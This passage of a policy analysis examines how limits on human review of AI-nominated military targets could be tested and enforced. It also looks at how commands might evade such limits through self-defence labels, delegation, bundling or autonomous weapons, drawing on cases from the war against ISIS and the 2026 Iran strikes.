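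A targeting cell could test its reviewers by planting a file that labels a school as a barracks. Doing this among live nominations would be dangerous, because if a reviewer approved the file and nobody withdrew it, a missile could hit the school. Exercises are much safer, but reviewers in them know that nobody will die and may be looking for tricks.

Suppose a reviewer in an exercise catches none of 20 planted errors. If the reviewer's true catch rate is p, the chance of missing all 20 is (1 − p)^20. The upper limit on p, with 95 percent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

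(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true catch rate is therefore below about 14 percent, at least for errors like the planted ones, which is enough reason to stop someone reviewing targets. By the same calculation, someone who catches all 20 has a true rate above about 86 percent, so they could still be missing one error in eight. To demonstrate a rate above 95 percent, a reviewer would have to catch 59 planted errors without a miss.

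Such tests take time if the planted errors are rare enough to be realistic. If one file in 50 has a planted error and reviewers are capped at 12 files a day, one reviewer would need 83 days to see 20 planted errors. A cell of 42 reviewers would see 20 in about two days. Commanders could learn quickly whether the cell as a whole was missing errors, but would need months to judge each reviewer.

The 2026 proposals come close to this without requiring it. Under Schiff's bill, testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and called for tests under realistic time pressure.

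### Limits on errors

Instead of regulating reviews, a government could limit how often targets are wrong and let commanders decide how to meet that limit. Slotkin's bill takes a similar approach to waivers, allowing one only if the probability that a system produces a result "inconsistent with commander intent" does not exceed the documented error rate of trained people doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. This condition would apply to autonomous weapons, not to software like Maven, but lawmakers could write a similar standard for target nominations.

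An error limit is attractive because a force with better software could review targets faster once it had shown that the results were sound. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight of AI in targeting, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improved. Some testing may already be legally required. A Völkerrechtsblog article on the Minab strike argues that the obligation to verify targets must include measures to ensure that an AI system is accurate and reliable.

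Comparing error rates, however, ignores the number of targets. If people are wrong about 5 percent of 100 targets, they cause five wrong strikes. A system that is wrong about 4 percent of 1,000 targets would meet Slotkin's standard but cause 40 wrong strikes.

"Commander intent" is also a poor measure of error for target nominations. A missile that hit the Minab school arguably did what the commander intended, because the building was on the target list. The bill would also require test results on misidentified targets, but these would help only if the testers counted an outdated database entry as a misidentification. The comparison also requires a documented human error rate, and no military appears to have published one for target review.

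Outcomes are especially hard to establish during a war. In May 2026, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). Evidence may also be scarcest for the strikes that received the shortest review. Waldman and Paradis report RAND's finding that the team tracking civilian casualties in the war against Islamic State received significantly less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones.

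Even with full access to the site, investigators might find a body and still not know whether the man was a fighter. Civilian deaths are also an unreliable sign of error, because a lawful strike can kill civilians and a mistaken one can destroy an empty building. If a reviewer rejects a nomination, usually nobody finds out whether the rejection was correct.

The attacker's own criteria may be wrong as well. Mysyshyn warned that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. If the military used those criteria to calculate its error rate, the rate could look excellent. An outcome standard is therefore more useful in tests, where evaluators know the right answers, than as the main limit on a campaign in progress.

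### American oversight in 2026

The Pentagon's 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan would have supplied some of the necessary staff and data. It set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The department had hired specialists and was building a shared database of civilian harm, which it expected to start using on 1 October 2025.

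Then the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed major cuts. The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The Army ended funding for the database and for instructors who trained red teams, which challenge plans and help prevent mistaken target identification. The senior steering committee did not meet between December 2024 and September 2025, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

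The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might fail to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal obligations. Some critics thought the report too mild, and a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept. Just Security interprets the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is breaking federal law. It also notes concerns about the office's political independence, because the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and had ties to the successor.

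The report had little immediate effect. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, and the inspector general could only mark the recommendation as unresolved and ask for more details. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the office that tests weapons responsible for checking that AI systems work in realistic conditions, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

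In 2022, Waldman and Paradis proposed an automatic, independent audit of every strike that bypassed the normal approval process. They were responding to reports that American units had avoided that process by claiming self-defence. They argued that people take more care when they are certain someone will check their work. The audit could be lighter if the unit had followed more of the normal steps.

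Their proposal would fit these limits well, although they were not writing about AI. The military could audit every strike under a waiver and a random sample of the rest. Auditing 5 percent of the 2,000 Iranian targets would mean 100 audits. If each took two working days, Central Command's civilian-harm team could finish in 20 working days at its former size of ten, compared with 200 for the one person left after the cuts. Units would also have to save their video and logs for the auditors to examine.

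Klasing's proposal would need fewer people. She wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI was involved in each incident, which the current law doesn't specifically require. The military would then have to record which strikes had relied on AI, though the reports wouldn't show how long anyone had reviewed a target.

Congress may soon press harder on these questions. Ten Democratic lawmakers, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, told the Pentagon in July that the cuts had left it unable to meet its legal duties on civilian harm (The Intercept, 2026). Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Democrats were in the minority at the time but won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig expects Smith to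 chair the House Armed Services Committee from January 2027 and Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate committee's AI provisions, to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Defense Readout*, 2026).

As chairs, they could hold hearings and subpoena review logs. It is less certain whether the law will require the Pentagon to keep them. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the outgoing Congress still had to negotiate the final 2027 defence act in mid-November and had very little time left.

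## Where the pressure goes when review is slowed

When a reviewer spends longer on each target, the other targets wait longer. The wait grows much faster than the review time, so it is easy to underestimate.

Suppose software sends one reviewer an average of 18 nominations an hour. If a review takes two minutes on average, each nomination takes an average of five minutes to clear, including three in the queue. If reviews take three minutes, that average rises to 30 minutes. If they take four, the reviewer can finish only 15 an hour, and the backlog keeps growing by three an hour. After an eight-hour shift, about 24 nominations would be waiting, and a new one would take more than an hour and a half to reach the front.

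The first two figures come from a standard formula in queueing theory:

average stay in hours = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − nominations per hour)

Suppose 18 nominations arrive each hour. At two minutes each, the reviewer can finish 30 an hour, and in a simple queueing model the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(30 − 18) of an hour, or five minutes. At three minutes each, the reviewer can finish 20, and the average rises to 1/(20 − 18) of an hour, or 30 minutes. The reviewer is then busy for an average of 54 minutes an hour, so a backlog from one busy spell takes a long time to clear.

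The formula assumes that nominations arrive at random, that one reviewer handles them one at a time, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that every nomination waits its turn and that the average rates stay the same. Real targeting would break these assumptions, in ways that could make stays longer or shorter. A satellite pass might produce a hundred nominations at once, which would lengthen the wait. More uniform reviews would shorten it: if every review took exactly three minutes, the average stay would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. Nominations of mobile targets also drop out of the queue when the targets move away.

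Slowing review matters little for a warehouse that the command plans to strike next week. When targets are urgent, a reviewer with no minimum review time can clear the backlog by working faster. A binding minimum prevents that, so the command has to change something else.

### Fewer nominations, larger files or more reviewers

The command can raise the confidence score required for the software to nominate a target. If this cut the flow from 18 nominations an hour to 12, and a reviewer took four minutes over each, a nomination would spend an average of 20 minutes waiting and under review, and the backlog would not keep growing. Civilians would probably benefit too, if low-scoring nominations are wrong more often than high-scoring ones. The command would lose some real targets, and the reviewer would still receive the errors that the software had scored highly.

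Bundling several targets into one file is a worse response. If analysts put three buildings in each file, 18 nominations become six files, and a four-minute review leaves 80 seconds per building. Grouping can be sensible when two vehicles are part of the same missile battery, but it also lets reviewers treat evidence against one object as evidence against its neighbours.

A strike in November 2016 illustrates the danger, although nobody suggests that the Americans grouped the targets to avoid a review limit. A special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory in a Syrian village. Its operators saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They hit a truck that had left the compound, which appeared to set off secondary explosions. Based on the bags and the explosions, the operators received approval to strike three buildings. After online reports that a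 nearby strike had killed nine civilians and hurt more than twelve, the military reviewed the case. Its findings contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence. Azmat Khan describes the case in a December 2021 New York Times investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

Adding a second reviewer shortens the queue more than most people would expect. If two reviewers share the 18 nominations and each takes four minutes per file, a file spends an average of just over six minutes waiting and under review, only slightly longer than with one reviewer working twice as fast. The earlier staffing formula suggests that commands could provide a second reviewer.

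The benefit to civilians depends on who the new reviewers are, because a novice who takes the full four minutes could easily miss more than an experienced analyst who takes two. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND Corporation assessment required by Congress, found that junior staff without formal training often filled the military's civilian-casualty cells and learned on the job. Those cells assess reports of harm and do not approve targets, so the finding is only a hint of how commands might fill new reviewing posts.

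### Cutting the steps after approval

When review is slower, fewer files reach the lawyers and the staff who estimate collateral damage, which should give them more time for each. But if the strike has a deadline, they have less time, because every minute added to the review is taken from the later steps. A hurried estimate of collateral damage could then harm civilians more than the careful review helped them.

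Khan's investigation drew on the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in the war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Analysts sometimes scanned the area for as little as 11 seconds before concluding that no civilians were there. In March 2017, strikes on two supposed ISIS headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, killed at least ten civilians. Before the strikes, analysts had one minute of video of the first building and less than two minutes of the second.

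Lack of time does not fully explain what happened at Tabqa. The military had identified the targets earlier, and commanders had chosen to wait until their Syrian partners were entering the city. The intelligence on both headquarters consisted of single reports from months before. Khan says that surveillance drones were often in short supply, so a force might give its reviewers plenty of time but have no drone footage for them to review.

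Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied that targeting staff facing credible threats often "do not have the luxury of time" and that the fog of war can lead to tragic decisions. That is a fair point about troops under fire, but at the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance.

Staff can also rework an estimate until it passes. In 2015 American planners prepared an attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, for the Dutch air force, which would strike only if no civilian deaths were expected. They recalculated the plan with different munitions until their model predicted no deaths. The bombs set off a huge secondary explosion, and as many as 70 people died. A limit can usefully lead planners to choose a smaller weapon, but these planners met it without accounting for the danger of a secondary explosion. A target reviewer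 might similarly meet a corroboration rule by finding a second source that repeats the first.

The assessment after a strike is probably the easiest step to cut, because nobody is waiting for it. A planned strike in Mosul in January 2017 killed 16 civilians in what the military had believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no civilian casualties and rejected a report of civilian deaths as not credible. It acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from a newspaper. A poor assessment can keep commanders from learning that their pre-strike reviews are failing.

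### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

The most dangerous way around a review limit is to move a strike into a category that the limit doesn't cover. Waldman and Paradis explain that the joint targeting manual covers deliberate and dynamic strikes but does not explicitly include self-defence strikes. American forces may use self-defence strikes against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and troops can call them in without the layers of command that the targeting process requires.

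Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that carried out a significant part of the air war against ISIS in Syria. In accounts the New York Times published in December 2021, people who had worked with the cell said it frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. According to the newspaper, the cell "began claiming that nearly every strike was in self-defense", even when the targets were miles from any fighting, because the label let it move quickly with little oversight. Relatively low-ranking commandos ordered most of the strikes.

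An air strike hit a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019. Partner fighters had said they were under attack and that no civilians were in the area. An American ground commander then called in three 500-pound bombs, which Waldman and Paradis say killed more than 60 women and children. Staff at the air operations centre in Qatar were watching drone footage of the area and at first did not know who had dropped the bombs.

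The 2017 strike on the Tabqa Dam also surprised that centre. Special operations forces had a bomber drop three 2,000-pound bombs on the dam, although it was reportedly on a "do not strike" list and analysts had advised using only low-yield munitions. Waldman and Paradis are not sure whether the strike technically counted as self-defence or dynamic.

It is uncertain how widespread the practice became. One Air Force officer, speaking to the New York Times, estimated that self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of American sorties by late 2018, though the share could have risen because other strikes fell. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, also concludes that certain units relied too heavily on self-defence claims and so sidestepped rules that senior commanders and civilian officials had imposed.

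Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who directed strikes, rejects this account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He says that every strike cell worked under a senior commander and that the rules of engagement allow American forces to defend their partners. The rules set no distance limit on what counts as a threat. An artillery piece can be miles from the front and still within range of friendly troops.

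Bryant is right that distance alone proves little. He is less convincing in his third example, where he would also allow a self-defence strike on a known enemy commander who is coordinating further attacks. The commander may well be a lawful target, but an attack he is planning for next week leaves time for an ordinary review. If such a commander counts as an imminent threat, so could much of an enemy's leadership.

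The Pentagon's review of Baghuz, led by General Michael Garrett, found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war and no evidence of a cover-up. Common Dreams reports that it found failures to follow policy at several levels of command, which had delayed the reporting of civilian casualties. A former evaluator in the Pentagon inspector general's office disputed the wider conclusion and said he had seen senior officials try to bury reports of the strike. Garrett's finding may worry someone drafting a review limit more than the evaluator's account, because if Garrett is right, a unit can use the self-defence route and kill dozens of civilians without breaking any of the rules on using force.

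Abolishing the route would be reckless. In 2018, at Deir al-Zour in Syria, about 40 American special operators held off some 500 Russian mercenaries and pro-government fighters without casualties, largely because of air strikes. Waldman and Paradis note that the Americans had identified that threat themselves and that the orders seem to have gone through the air operations centre. Forces can evidently defend themselves urgently without hiding the strike from everyone else.

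This history is strong evidence that a unit under pressure can use an exempt category heavily, but weaker evidence that review limits cause the problem, because nobody measured what the same unit would have done under looser rules.

### Delegating approval in Iraq and Syria

Commanders can also reduce a queue openly, by letting more officers approve targets, as they did in the war against ISIS. In the first year, only the four-star level at Central Command could approve a strike that might cause significant civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In September 2015, that authority passed to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the commander of the campaign, who gave it to one-star generals overseeing strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later, his successor, Stephen Townsend, extended it to colonels.

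Delay was part of the reason. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explained that fleeting targets can be missed because asking a higher headquarters takes time. The Washington Times (2017) described rules approved in December 2016, under President Obama, that let lower-level commanders authorise strikes without asking Townsend or other senior leaders. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, reported the coalition's assurance that these strikes would face the same scrutiny as before.

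Recorded civilian casualties rose between 2015 and 2017, and people disagree about how much delegation contributed. A 2018 Pentagon review found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties", and Bryant quotes this in defence of the strike cells. But Just Security noticed a footnote stating that the review did not try to explain why casualties rose, which makes it a poor basis for ruling out delegation as a cause.

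Two members of the study group also dissented, arguing that a study based on interviews would miss cases of mistaken identity because the people who made such mistakes usually don't know it. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises their objection. Khan's findings are consistent with their argument. Misidentification appears in 4 percent of cases in the military's records, but it was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents her team investigated on the ground. Those sites may not be typical of the whole war.

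Other causes also contributed. Townsend blamed the fighting in western Mosul, a densely built area that many civilians could not leave, according to The Cipher Brief. In another interview with The Cipher Brief, Keane, of the Institute for the Study of War, saw no spike in Iraq and attributed the rise in Syria to less capable ground partners. Micah Zenko, a researcher who studies American air strikes, doubted that urban fighting explained everything. In *Civilian Casualties Soared in Iraq and Syria in 2017* (2018), he told The Intercept that the choice of weapon mattered more in one case, when American forces dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers in Mosul. The secondary explosions killed over 100 civilians.

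RAND's study of the battle for Raqqa suggests that several of these causes worked together. The coalition kept most of its own troops away from the fighting and relied on Syrian partners with little training in protecting civilians. It then carried out self-defence strikes for those partners on a compressed timeline, which probably increased the harm to civilians, CBS News reported.

Delegation may well have added to the harm, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes using the public evidence. Military Times reported that the Pentagon had also begun to accept higher civilian casualties at the same time. With a review limit, delegation could even help civilians. A colonel with half an hour for each file should do better than a general with 43 seconds, as long as the colonel has the same evidence and can refuse a target without damaging his career.

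### Removing the approval altogether

A commander could avoid a limit on approvals by using weapons that don't need approval for each target. In Wesley and Poynton's example, a single authorisation covers an hour of autonomous attacks on armoured vehicles. If the system finds 30 vehicles, a rule that applies only to targets awaiting a person's decision would count one approval or none.

Switching to an autonomous weapon to avoid a review limit might be safe in open desert with no civilians nearby. It would be a bad choice in a town, where the command would be replacing a slow check of each target with no individual check. No armed force is publicly known to have switched for this reason, but the incentive would appear as soon as a legislature regulated decision-support systems more strictly than autonomous weapons. A limit that applied to every target selected by software, whether or not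 a person approves it, would remove that incentive.

### When displacement cancels the benefit

Limits would simply move the pressure elsewhere if a command had to make a fixed number of strikes and could always find an exempt way to make them. Neither condition holds everywhere, so the evidence above does not prove that moving the pressure is all that limits do.

Suppose a force carries out 800 reviewed strikes a month, 10 percent of which hit the wrong target, and 200 self-defence strikes, 20 percent of which hit the wrong target. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 wrong strikes. A new limit cuts the reviewed strikes to 400 and their error rate to 5 percent, but commanders carry out 300 of the lost strikes as self-defence strikes instead. The reviewed strikes now include 20 wrong ones and the 500 self-defence strikes include 100, so the total is still 120.

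In this invented case, displacing three-quarters of the lost strikes exactly cancels the benefit. If commanders displaced only half, the total would fall to 100, and with no displacement it would fall to 60. A limit can therefore still be useful despite substantial displacement, unless the exempt strikes are much more dangerous than the reviewed ones.

Restrictions may lower the number of strikes. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American think tank that promotes air power, argues that strict rules on civilian casualties kept the early bombing of ISIS sporadic and, together with a mistaken strategy, needlessly prolonged the campaign by two years or more. This is a critic's argument, and no one tested it against a looser campaign. But if it is even partly right, commanders did not find a way around every rule, and fewer strikes may have harmed civilians living under ISIS by delaying the group's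 defeat.

A limit could also improve the nominations. Analysts who know their command can review only 200 files a day have a reason to send the best 200, and to find a recent photograph for each before sending it. They might instead send the targets that are quickest to approve. A count of approvals might not distinguish between the two, so investigators would need to check the files for errors.

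To tell these outcomes apart, a military should record the number of strikes by each route before and after the limit begins. Each route's share of strikes would mislead, because if reviewed strikes fell from 800 to 400 and self-defence strikes stayed at 200, the self-defence share would rise from 20 to 33 percent although nobody had relabelled any strikes. The number of self-defence strikes could also rise without relabelling, for example if attacks on friendly troops became heavier. Introducing the limit in some strike cells a few months before others would help, because the cells without it would show how much the fighting had changed.

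The table lists what investigators could look for and a companion rule for each response. Waldman and Paradis proposed the audits, and the other rules are suggestions.

| Response to the limit | Sign in the records | Companion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the software's threshold | Fewer nominations, with a smaller share wrong | Sample the discarded nominations for urgent threats |
| Bundling targets | More buildings or vehicles per file | Count each one separately towards the time and the cap |
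| Using less experienced reviewers | New reviewers miss more planted errors | Require a passing score before they review real targets |
| Cutting later steps | Shorter video, damage estimates or legal reviews | Set minimum contents for each and keep every version of an estimate |
| Delegating approval | Lower ranks approve more and refuse less | Give each rank the same evidence and a right to refer doubtful cases upwards |
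| Claiming self-defence | More claims without more attacks on friendly forces | Record the specific threat at the time and audit every such strike |
| Using autonomous weapons | More targets attacked without individual approval | Apply the limits to every target that software selects |

The rule on self-defence probably matters most, because a strike called in as self-defence avoids almost all the other checks. The rule need not delay the strike. The person calling it in would state over the radio who was about to attack whom, and an auditor could later compare the recording with the video. In Baghuz, the ground commander would have had to identify the threat on the record while people in Qatar were watching the same place on their screens.

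These rules would need people to run them. Just Security reports that by the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 specialists in civilian harm, many of whom worked inside the planning and targeting process. ProPublica reports that around 200 people were assigned to the work. They would have been well placed to notice strikes moving from one route to another, but cuts that began in 2025 have removed much of that capacity.
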